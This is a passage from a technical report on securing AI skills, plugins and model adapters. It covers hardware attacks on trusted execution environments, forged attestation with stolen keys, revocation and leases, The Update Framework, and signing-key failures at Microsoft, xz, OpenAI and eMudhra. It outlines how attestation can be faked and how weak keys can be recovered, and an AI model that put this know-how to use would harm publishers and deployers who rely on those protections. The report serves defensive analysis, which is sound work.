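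The design also addresses much of the objection to locks that depend on hidden code. The publisher can let anyone read the program that decrypts the adapter, because the customer can't read the key out of the TEE's memory. But a measurement is only a hash of the program's image, so approving it gives little assurance unless someone has examined the image. The client needs readable source code and a way to confirm that it produces the measured image. Otherwise the approved program could send the client's contracts to the adapter's owner and still pass attestation.

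### Physical attacks on the memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs that involve inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory:

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | Systems attacked | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Redirects memory addresses to reach protected data |
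| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Observes encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Observes encrypted data |

The costs of the first two are from The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) compares its figure with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts with simple tools. TEE.fail was the first of the three to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

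WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result. An attacker who watches long enough can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them, including the attestation key on Intel machines. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap recovered a machine's key within 45 minutes.

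Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which resisted such attacks, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server version supports up to 1 TB. A language model needs the extra memory, so going back to the older design isn't practical for adapters.

The attacker has to open the server, so a remote thief can't use these methods on one in a guarded building. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says data-centre maintenance staff and government agencies are among those who could carry out the attack, and that it leaves no trace.

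### A stolen attestation key

Someone with a machine's attestation key can sign a quote for software that isn't running in a TEE. Chuang and colleagues took a key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate" and used it to sign whatever reports they wanted, so a stricter policy on updates would not have helped.

An adapter's owner would see a quote with the approved measurements, the right challenge and a matching connection key, so all four conditions for release would appear to hold. The owner would then send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, and the thief could copy the unlocked adapter to any number of machines. The same deception could lead a client to send its contracts to a machine where anyone could read them.

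An attacker who extracts the key from one machine can use forged quotes on another, so one broken server can undermine every publisher whose policy accepts any genuine, updated chip. Larger models are exposed to the same problem, because Chuang and colleagues also passed attestation for NVIDIA's protected graphics cards while running the work without protection, partly by presenting evidence from another computer as their own.

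This is a serious weakness for deployment binding, because the publisher often distrusts the server's owner. A law firm that wanted to copy an adapter could buy a suitable machine and open the machine in its own office. The expense and skill required would still deter most customers, and a cheap adapter wouldn't be worth the effort.

### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this type out of scope, not defects in their products. Intel repeated this position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" for this reason.

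The replies are consistent with what both companies had already published about physical attackers. They are reasonable for a server in a well-run data centre, where the TEE protects against hostile software and physical security keeps intruders out, but they are little help to a publisher whose adapter runs on a customer's premises.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that partially defends against Battering RAM by adding protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses. Intel doesn't claim that this mode adds protection against attackers who only observe the encrypted data. SecurityWeek (2025) lists the WireTap team's suggestions, which include faster memory connections and encryption that doesn't produce the same output whenever it encrypts the same data. Faster connections alone are evidently not enough, since TEE.fail soon succeeded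 on the newer DDR5 memory. Changing the encryption would require new hardware, and Intel has told researchers that it can't change it on current chips with a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor already in use.

### Checking who holds the machine

The responses in 2026 have mostly tried to establish who controls a server, so that a publisher can refuse machines that an attacker might control. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft dated 23 July 2026) defines Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner.

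Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a similar system for several makers' chips. It relies on the chip ID, a number unique to each processor:

1. An organisation reads the chip ID of each of its servers from evidence signed by the processor's maker.
2. It signs a certificate for each chip ID and publishes the certificates.
3. During attestation, the publisher compares the chip ID in the maker's evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate, and withholds the adapter's key if they differ.

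An attacker who steals the attestation key from a server at home can forge quotes, but the maker's certificate ties that key to the home server's chip ID. No trusted organisation has signed a certificate for that ID, so the publisher rejects the quotes. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with several alternatives, including the first three in this table:

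| System | Who vouches for the machine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Works only with SEV-SNP, and AMD intends it for cloud providers |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only with SGX and TDX |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Registration needs expensive checks and a majority vote |
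| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that signs its own certificates | A prototype, tested on emulated hardware for Arm's system |

Sakurai has an obvious interest in the comparison. TEE Anchor's low cost has a drawback, since the scheme relies on the organisation's own assurance that its servers are physically secure, whereas Proof of Cloud can send members to inspect them. None of this protects a server from the customer who owns it. A publisher who distrusts the customer would have to release keys only to machines in an independent data centre, which rules out customers who must keep their data on their own premises.

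Ownership checks are also weak against an attack that needs no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each firmware version *v*, from 0 to 255, receives a secret derived from the root secret *S* by repeated hashing:

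*s_v* = *H*(*H*(…*H*(*S*)…)), with 255 − *v* rounds of hashing

Old firmware can hash its secret to get the secrets of older versions, but it can't reverse the hash to get those of newer ones. Someone who has *S* itself can derive every version's secret and so forge a report for any version, including one that fixes every known flaw.

Shen and Qin reported the extraction to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack depends on a flaw the company had already disclosed. The reply is unconvincing, since the design was meant to protect new firmware from flaws in old firmware. The attack requires control of the host and its firmware, but a TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control.

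A dishonest administrator at an approved cloud company could use this attack on a server whose chip ID is on every publisher's list. The ownership check would pass because the company owns the machine. The demonstration covers only Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a cautious publisher can refuse to release keys to them.

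## Revocation, expiry and how far a compromise spreads

A publisher can refuse to send an adapter's key to a suspicious machine, but that does nothing about copies already running elsewhere. When somebody discovers that a component is bad, hosts that have already accepted it need to stop using it. Registries and publishers have four main ways to bring that about:

| Response | What reaches a host that already has the component | What happens if the host is offline |
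|---|---|---|
| Removal from the registry | Nothing | It keeps running the component |
| Revocation list | A notice, when the host next checks the list | It keeps running the component, unless it refuses to run anything it can't check |
| Forced update | A clean version or a command to delete the component | It keeps running the component until it reconnects |
| Lease that nobody renews | Nothing, and the host's permission runs out | It stops when the lease expires |

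A revocation list contains the hashes, keys or publishers that hosts should reject. Blocking a hash stops only one version, and an attacker can get a new hash by changing a single letter. Hosts can instead block a publisher's key, but that rejects everything signed with it, including legitimate releases.

A forced update can clean a machine without waiting for its user to act. But the attacker in the skills.sh campaign delivered malware through a later update, so automatic updates are only as safe as the account that publishes them. Hosts that pin their components will reject the clean version at first. For an adapter, deletion is safer than an emergency replacement, which nobody has tested with the deployer's base model.

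With a lease, the host runs a component only while the host has recent permission from a licence authority, the server that issues and renews leases. The authority withdraws the component by not renewing the lease, so an attacker can't keep it running by blocking messages. A deployer could set back the computer's clock or remove the check, as with any software lock. That matters less here than in software licensing because most deployers want a bad component to stop. But malware that controls the whole host could also disable the check.

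None of the four responses recovers a stolen password. Zenity Labs advises anyone whose agent ran the skills.sh malware to treat the whole host as compromised, and anyone who can't rule out that it ran to replace every credential the malware could have reached.

### What skill and plugin registries do now

Skill registries mostly rely on removal. When SkillHub found five malicious skills, it put warnings on their pages, blocked downloads and installations, and removed the skills from its listings. It gave people who had already installed them a search command to run on their own machines. The warnings are useful because a user who looks up an installed skill learns why it was removed.

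Removing one listing may not stop a compromise from spreading. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, ClawHub removed a fake command-line tool on 3 February 2026, but a renamed variant remained active with nearly 100 installs. *Technical Report* (2026), published in May, found that some of the 30 or more malicious skills documented in February were still available.

The nearest thing to a revocation list for ClawHub is Clawdex, a tool from an outside company, Koi. It scans skills before and after installation and flags any linked to known campaigns, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace*. Koi has since added its later findings to the tool, according to its *ClawHavoc* (2026), but Clawdex helps only people who choose to run it.

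Fixes to Claude Code plugins can reach existing users more easily. Anthropic supports automatic updates through plugin marketplaces, and users can also refresh their local copy of a marketplace with a command. Either method could deliver a corrected plugin if the publisher is honest and still controls the account.

A third-party code library, documented in Docs.rs' *Module plugin_blocklist*, has a function that finds installed plugins their marketplace no longer lists, uninstalls them and records them as flagged. Delisting a plugin therefore uninstalls it from every host that runs the function. But anyone who can edit the marketplace's list can then delete plugins from all those hosts, and a publisher who merely retires a plugin takes it away from everyone still using it.

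None of these registries appears to publish a signed revocation list that hosts must consult before loading a component.

### How slowly revocation has worked in code signing

The best measurements of revocation come from Windows software, where certificate authorities issue signing certificates to publishers and revoke them after abuse. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured the time from the first detection of malware signed with a certificate to the public notice that the certificate had been revoked. The median delay was 38 days, the average was 171.4 days and the longest was 1,553 days.

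Industry rules give certificate authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerts them to a problem. The measured delays also include the time before anyone alerted them, so they don't show that the authorities alone were slow. But the measurements leave out certificates that the authorities never revoked.

Most abused certificates are not revoked. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, identified 11,797 certificates that had signed malware and found that authorities had revoked 2,072 of them (17.56%). A 2017 study found that 27 of 111 had been revoked (24%), but that sample is too small to show that the rate has fallen. Of the 228,206 malware samples signed with certificates from public authorities, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's signature checker with revocation checks included.

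Revoking a certificate doesn't necessarily invalidate what it has signed. Windows programs can carry a trusted timestamp, which keeps a signature valid after the certificate expires. When an authority revokes a certificate, it chooses an effective date, and programs signed before that date remain valid. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) described malware whose signatures remained valid after revocation for this reason. They proposed hard revocation, which invalidates everything the certificate signed.

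Hard revocation also breaks the publisher's legitimate programs, and Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft. But choosing a later revocation date is risky. For 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates, the date was later than the first abuse, which left 2,792 malicious samples valid.

Some certificates, known as "ghost certificates", can no longer be revoked. Windows accepts a revocation notice only if the authority signs it with the key that signed the certificate. Once that key's own certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy the key, and then nobody can sign a notice that Windows will accept. Zhao and colleagues, who use the term, found that 3,789 of the 9,725 abused but unrevoked certificates met these conditions.

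Revocation can also fail on the computer that checks the signature. Kim and colleagues found that Windows usually runs a program without warning if it can't get revocation information, although industry rules require it to treat the program as unsigned. In their collection, 788 certificates lacked an address for checking revocation. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe Code Signing Certificate* investigated why Windows also loaded malicious drivers, which run with very high privileges, even though their stolen certificates had been revoked.

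A list can also go out of date without anyone noticing. WLUG's *Windows Driver-Signing Doesn't Work* (2022), a post on a Linux users' mailing list, gives a second-hand example, quoting a report that Windows 10 had not updated its list of vulnerable drivers in almost three years.

When an AI component is signed through Sigstore, the log does much the same job as a timestamp on Windows. It shows that the component was signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature still verifies after the certificate expires. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account, deployers therefore can't rely on expiry to invalidate what the attacker signed. They have to block the bad hashes or reject everything the publisher signed after a certain date, which is hard to choose if they don't know when the takeover happened.

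### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software updates, begun in 2009, that aims to limit the damage when an attacker steals a key or controls the download server. It divides the authority to approve files among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline |
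| Targets | The hash and size of every approved component | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online, so that a program can sign it automatically |

The targets role can limit a publisher to signing for its own components. If Anthropic's key covers only pdf-processing, someone who steals it can't approve a new version of another company's skill.

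Each role can also require several signatures. If root needs two of three keys, one stolen key is not enough to change which keys hosts trust. This is the simplest form of threshold signature scheme, where each key holder signs separately and the host counts the valid signatures.

A host that wants the current version of pdf-processing works through the files in order:

1. It looks for a newer root file and checks that enough keys have signed it.
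2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the hash in the timestamp file.
4. It downloads the targets file and checks that its version matches the one in the snapshot file.
5. It downloads the skill and compares its size and hash with those in the targets file.

The version numbers prevent a rollback attack, in which an attacker serves an old file as if it were new. Suppose the host has already seen timestamp file 41, which leads to a corrected version of the skill. An attacker who controls the download server then offers file 40, which leads to the vulnerable version. Both files have genuine signatures, but the host rejects file 40 because its number is lower.

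The attacker could instead keep serving file 41 after the registry has published file 42. TUF calls this a freeze attack, and it could hide a revocation. The host can't see that file 42 exists, but file 41 soon expires, and the host then knows that something is wrong. This follows the principle in The Update Framework's *Security* that "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp file has a short life so that hosts can detect freeze attacks quickly, which means a program has to re-sign it at regular intervals.

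Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these regular signatures as "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and the threat they address as narrow. That is a fair criticism for software that seldom needs an urgent fix, but an attacker who hides removals is a much greater concern for a skill registry that removes malware every week.

The design handles the replacement of stolen keys well. The root role signs a new root file that lists the new keys, and the signatures must meet the thresholds set by both the old file and the new one. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A host that has been offline for a year can catch up one version at a time. FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1*, a recent TUF-based design from an open-source group for financial software, limits a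 host to 32 root versions in one refresh and then prompts the user to retry.

The chain breaks if an attacker steals enough root keys to meet the threshold. Hosts then need to get a new root file through another channel, and the TUF specification advises assuming that the attacker has already installed malware on those hosts.

To withdraw a bad skill, the targets role signs a new metadata file that leaves it out. Hosts that receive the new file can no longer download the skill through TUF, but TUF doesn't delete installed copies or stop them from running. When a metadata file has expired, TUF only aborts the update and reports the problem. The specification leaves the next step to the software that uses TUF.

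A host could close that gap by loading a component only if an unexpired TUF targets file still lists its hash. Removing the hash would then revoke the component, and a host that missed the update would stop loading it once the old file expired.

Uptane, the version for vehicles, has the same four roles. Its standard covers attackers who try to stop a car from installing an update as well as those who try to take control of the car.

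### A bad skill on 500 hosts

Suppose a bad skill spreads to 50 hosts a day, and somebody discovers it after ten days. By then 500 hosts have it. They have run it for an average of five days each, so the exposure before discovery is already

500 × 5 = 2,500 host-days

The registry removes the skill immediately. If nobody takes any other action, all 500 hosts keep running it, which adds 15,000 host-days over the next 30 days.

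If every host checks a revocation list once a day, at times spread evenly over the day, the average host stops after half a day. The additional exposure is

500 × 0.5 = 250 host-days

With a seven-day lease and evenly spread renewals, the average host has 3.5 days left when the authority stops renewing:

500 × 3.5 = 1,750 host-days

The daily check's sevenfold advantage assumes that every host can reach the list. If 50 of the 500 hosts can't connect for 30 days and keep running the skill, they add 1,500 host-days to the daily check's total. The lease total doesn't change, because the lease runs out whether or not the host is online.

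| Response | Further exposure if every host is online | Further exposure if 50 hosts are offline for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only, over 30 days | 15,000 host-days | 15,000 host-days |
| Daily revocation check | 250 | 1,725 |
| Seven-day lease | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Both | About 250 | About 400 |

A deployer can therefore get most of the benefit of the revocation list and the lease by using both. The list quickly stops online hosts from using a revoked component, and the lease limits how long offline hosts can keep using it.

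The calculation assumes that the skill spreads at a constant rate and only through this registry, that nobody uninstalls it by hand, and that every host enforces the list or lease. It also assumes that leases last exactly seven days, that hosts renew them only when they run out, and that the 50 offline hosts lose their connection at the moment of discovery. It treats every host-day as equally harmful, which isn't true of a skill that steals passwords.

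The most optimistic assumption is that somebody adds the skill to the list on the day it is discovered. If adding it took 38 days, the median delay for Windows certificates, the 500 hosts would run the skill for another 19,000 host-days before any check could catch it. Checking every hour instead of every day would avoid only about 240 host-days. Leases have the same weakness, because the authority keeps renewing them until somebody tells it to stop.

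Earlier discovery reduces exposure by more than the proportion of days saved. If somebody had found the skill after five days, only 250 hosts would have had it, for an average of 2.5 days each. With the daily check, total exposure would have been 750 host-days instead of 2,750.

### When the licence authority fails

A lease can also stop components that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose one authority issues seven-day leases for honest components on 5,000 hosts, and its server fails. About 714 leases run out each day, and after a week every component has stopped. If the failure lasts ten days, the average host loses 6.5 days of use:

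5,000 × 6.5 = 32,500 host-days

That is more than 18 times the 1,750 host-days that the bad skill kept running under the lease. A day without a form-filling skill usually does less harm than a day with a malicious one. But an outage affects every component that depends on the authority, and an attacker could cause one by flooding the server with traffic.

Hosts can reduce the risk by renewing early. If each host renews halfway through its lease, it always has at least 3.5 days left, so a shorter outage stops nothing. But the average time left rises to 5.25 days, so the bad skill would run for 2,625 host-days after discovery instead of 1,750.

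### Failing open and failing closed

When a host can't complete a revocation check, it can fail open and run the component anyway, as Windows usually does, or fail closed and refuse to run it.

Failing open keeps people working through ordinary network faults, which are far more common than attacks. But it lets an attacker defeat revocation by blocking the host's connection to the list. A malicious skill with enough access to its host could block the connection itself, for example by changing the network settings. Failing closed prevents this, but it lets anyone who can block the connection shut the component down.

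A lease combines the two by having the host fail open for up to seven days and then fail closed. The deployer can set that period to suit what the component does. A skill that makes payments might have a lease of a few hours, because a false payment is hard to reverse and a person can usually make an urgent one by hand. A skill that formats documents in a sandbox with no network access could have a lease of a month, since it can do little harm and a stoppage would mostly be a nuisance.

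The choice is harder for something like the contract-review adapter. If the law firm has stopped reading penalty clauses itself, losing the adapter for a week would hurt the firm, and so would relying on a sabotaged one. The firm could make failing closed much less disruptive by keeping an older, separately approved adapter ready, or by making sure its lawyers can still do the review without one.

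## Who holds the keys

Whoever runs the licence authority controls the lease, and so decides how long the law firm's contract-review adapter can run without a fresh check. If the publisher or a cloud platform runs it instead of the firm, that company can also stop the adapter for its own reasons. Every binding key gives its holder the same kind of control. A binding key is any secret that lets its holder admit, unlock or vouch for a component.

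### Six possible holders

| Holder | What it can admit, unlock or block | If someone steals its key | If it loses its key | Whom it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Admits its own components and unlocks them for customers | Malware passes as the publisher's work wherever hosts trust it | It can't issue updates or licences until hosts accept a new key | Its own customers |
| Registry or platform | Admits or blocks anything in its catalogue | The thief can vouch for components under any publisher's name | Nobody can release anything new through it | Any publisher or user |
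| Deployer | Admits or blocks components on its own hosts | Bad components reach those hosts | Those hosts accept nothing new | Any publisher, but only from its own hosts |
| Hardware maker | Vouches for machines, so that publishers will send them adapter keys | The thief can pass off any computer as a genuine protected one | New machines can't get certificates | Owners of machines it won't certify |
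| Public body | Approves or bans publishers and certificate authorities | The thief can approve or ban anyone the body supervises | Approvals stop | Anyone subject to its rules |
| Joint group | Whatever enough of its members agree to | One stolen key achieves nothing | One lost key prevents nothing | Anyone, if enough members agree |

A deployer's key is the least useful to steal because it works only on the deployer's own hosts. That would make deployers the obvious keyholders if they had time to vet components, but a small firm that wants a few plugins can't investigate thousands of publishers, so it usually accepts whatever its registry accepts. In effect, the registry decides which components to trust for everyone who relies on it.

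A publisher's key is more dangerous because many deployers may trust it, though each can restrict it to that publisher's components. Deployers can't restrict a registry's key to one publisher's components, because the registry vouches for every publisher.

A hardware maker such as Intel has less direct power, since it can't put a skill on a law firm's computer. But a publisher that sends adapter keys only to attested machines relies on the maker to determine which machines are genuine. Someone who extracts the attestation key from one machine can deceive such a publisher, and someone with the maker's own certificate key could pass off any number of fake machines as genuine.

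### Four failures of signing power

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, the hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They used it to sign their own login tokens, which Microsoft's servers accepted as genuine.

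The key should have been useless to the hackers, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 and meant it only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft postponed the retirement, and a flaw in its checks let tokens signed with the key open business and government accounts too. The hackers could therefore get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

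The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because its staff had written their own alert, using a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations for how the hackers had stolen the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when they had stolen it.

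This key signed logins, not software, but a publisher's key can also reach too far if hosts don't check which components it covers.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz without stealing a key, after spending about two years gaining the authority to publish releases. The malicious versions came out in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, looked into why remote logins had become slightly slower and exposed the backdoor on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the malicious releases. A rule requiring two signatures might have stopped the release, but xz had only one other maintainer, who had little time for the project.

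OpenAI had to replace the signing certificate for its Mac apps twice in the spring of 2026. On 31 March, one of its automated signing jobs downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes from the timing of the job that the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, but the company treated it as stolen anyway. The company blames a configuration that fetched a tool by a movable label instead of a fixed hash and set no minimum age for new packages.

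OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April but scheduled the revocation for 8 May, because revoking the certificate could also stop people from installing or first opening genuine older apps. Until then, it relied on Apple's notarisation system. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that Apple hasn't scanned and approved. New apps signed with the old certificate could no longer be notarised, so if a thief had used it to sign a fake ChatGPT, macOS would have blocked the app unless the user overrode the warning.

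Then the TanStack attack in May reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware got into code repositories that contained signing certificates for the company's products and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no misuse, but it replaced the certificates and scheduled another revocation for 12 June. It had been introducing stricter download rules since the Axios attack, but these two computers didn't have them yet.

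A company can keep its signing key in a hardware device that produces signatures but never reveals the key. Malware that reads the company's code repository then won't find the key there, but malware that controls the signing job may still be able to request a signature.

Replacing a certificate also creates work for deployers. OpenAI told companies that keep lists of permitted Mac apps to update any rule that checked the certificate's fingerprint. Rules based on OpenAI's Apple team ID, which hadn't changed, might need no update. Using the team ID is more convenient, but a rule that checks nothing else would also accept a fake app signed with the stolen certificate until the certificate was revoked.

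The fourth failure was at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. On 17 October 2026, a researcher using the name Wayne reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight of its intermediate authorities, which sit between eMudhra's root key and the certificates it issues. Six were for websites and two were for signing code, Singh writes in *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised*. Microsoft trusted the code-signing authorities, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

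The mathematics of the flaw is simple. In this type of cryptography, the private key is a number *d*, and the public key is

*Q* = *d* × *G*

where *G* is a publicly known point on a curve. Finding *d* from *Q* is infeasible if *d* is a random number of about 384 bits. eMudhra's keys were between three and eight bits long, and one was the number 4, according to The Indian Express' *‘Potentially catastrophic’: Why eMudhra incident has rattled global web security* (2026). An attacker would have had at most 255 values to try.

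eMudhra's explanation, given in The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026), is that a fault in its key-generation ceremony produced a weak set of keys alongside the strong set, and the weak ones went to the browser makers. India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers could use them to sign malware as if it came from a trusted publisher, as Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026) reports. There is no confirmed case of anyone doing so.

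Public supervision did not catch the flaw either. In NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*, the digital-rights lawyer Apar Gupta asks how the flaw lasted 18 months despite what eMudhra called two years of independent audits. India's Controller of Certifying Authorities receives the company's audit reports every year, although the flaw did not affect the Indian services that the Controller regulates. An auditor would have found the flaw in under a second by trying the first few hundred possible private keys.

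### Threshold control in numbers

Keeping spare copies of a key protects its holder against loss, but each copy gives a thief another target. A joint group can reduce both risks by giving each member a separate key and requiring a certain number of signatures. If each of *n* members has an independent probability *p* of compromise, the probability that an attacker gets at least *k* keys is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

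where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from *n*. For five members, a 5% chance of compromise and a threshold of three, the terms are

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. The same formula gives the chance that the group can't act because too many members are unreachable. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, a three-of-five group is stuck when at least three are missing, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Other thresholds give these results:

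| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker has enough keys | Chance that the group can't act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures is a good compromise for these figures. The group can also permanently lose two keys and still approve replacements. If it needed all five signatures, losing one key would leave it unable to approve anything, including a replacement.

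All of this depends on the members being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw in the members' signing devices that exposes every key at once. The attacker's chance becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. Adding more members with the same device would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw.

A shared employer can have the same effect. If two of the five work for one company, and a single break-in there would expose both of their keys, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 0.7%. If three of them do, it is 5%, so the group is no safer than a single key holder. A group that coordinates through one website can also lose all its members at once when the site goes down.

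Giving people separate keys doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently what they sign. If five key holders all sign whatever the same program shows them, an attacker who controls that program can get all the signatures required.

### How Sigstore guards its root keys

Sigstore, the keyless signing service, depends on a small set of root keys. These keys authorise a list of trusted keys and certificates, including the certificate of Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, and the public key of its log, Rekor. Someone with enough root keys could make hosts trust a fake authority and a fake log, and then sign components in any publisher's name.

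Sigstore gave its root keys to five people at a live-streamed ceremony in June 2021. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* names two from Red Hat and one each from Google, New York University and Purdue University. Each created a key on a separate hardware device, and viewers could check the public keys as they appeared in a GitHub repository. The plan was for key holders to serve about 18 months on average and to meet every four months to publish an updated root file.

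A later playbook from Sigstore describes how the group approves a change:

1. An automated process prepares new root and targets files, which follow The Update Framework, on a separate branch of the public repository.
2. The key holders review the files, sign them with their YubiKeys, which are small USB security devices, and submit their signatures.
3. The organisers check the signatures, and at least three of the five must be valid.
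4. Two online keys, stored with Google Cloud, sign the snapshot and timestamp files.
5. The organisers test the result and publish it.

To remove a key holder, the organisers leave that person's key out of the next root file. Sigstore has since rewritten the process around new software, as Kukkonen (2024) announced in *Rewriting root signing*.

Sigstore signs the snapshot and timestamp files with online keys as a compromise. The files last only two weeks, according to Sigstore's *root-signing*, which is too short a time to gather the key holders for each renewal. A thief who got into the Google account could interfere with updates but couldn't approve a new certificate authority.

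The YubiKeys were a shared weakness. In September 2024, Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* disclosed a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon that could let an attacker copy signing keys from older devices. In *yubikey updates*, a post on Sigstore's GitHub page, the developer jku thought the flaw affected some or all of the devices that protect the root.

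Buying another brand wouldn't necessarily have avoided the flaw, because NinjaLab, which found it, believes it affects every Infineon security chip that runs the library. Such chips are also in electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets, though NinjaLab hadn't tested those products.

The flaw was much less serious for Sigstore than a stolen key usually is, because an attacker would need specialised equipment and the devices and PINs of three key holders. jku recommended replacing the devices but saw no emergency. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates, so the key holders couldn't install a fix. Replacing three or more keys at once was also awkward, because Sigstore's software probably didn't fully support collecting signatures from the old and new keys together.

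The three-of-five rule protects only the root. Everyday signing still depends on login providers such as GitHub, and Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that a compromised provider could lead Fulcio to issue certificates to the wrong people. Publishers would then have to spot the misuse in the public log.

### The dispute over platform control

The eMudhra case is strong evidence for giving platforms the power to block. Chrome and Firefox blocked the affected website certificates on the day of the report, Apple did so two days later, and Microsoft three days later. Most users were protected without having heard of eMudhra. India's cybersecurity agency issued its advisory four days after the report.

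Software outside the platforms' central controls took longer to fix. hoakley (2026), in *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*, tracked Apple's fixes for command-line tools that use their own list of trusted certificates. Current versions of macOS got the fix on 9 November and several older ones on 20 November. On macOS 10.14 and earlier, users have to remove the certificates by hand. An AI component that connects to the internet through such a tool could have trusted the weak keys for weeks after the browser on the same computer stopped.

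A platform that can block an authority in a day can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. When Google and Mozilla moved to withdraw trust from one of eMudhra's root certificates, the company estimated that about 30,000 certificates might have to move to another chain. Google warned that some legitimate websites could stop working in Chrome. The withdrawal was probably justified despite this disruption. If a registry blocked a skill publisher's account by mistake, the publisher could lose its users just as quickly and might have nobody to appeal to.

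Signing requirements can unintentionally exclude small publishers. Sigstore's founders built a free service partly because other code-signing systems were expensive and difficult for open-source projects, many of which have no legal identity. Keyless signing removes the fee, but the publisher still needs an account with an approved login provider, such as GitHub. If the provider suspends the account, the publisher can no longer sign under that identity.

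Lock-in is harder to notice because it can result from sensible security decisions. Suppose an agent accepts only skills signed by its developer's marketplace. Users get fewer malicious skills, but publishers have to accept the marketplace's terms. A company that wants to switch agents may also find that the new one rejects every skill the company has already approved.

People had much the same argument in the early 2000s over trusted computing, a plan to equip personal computers with security chips that could prove what software was running. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" because outside companies would control the computer instead of its owner. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that software companies could use it to prevent customers from opening their documents in rival programs, and that governments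 could use it for censorship.

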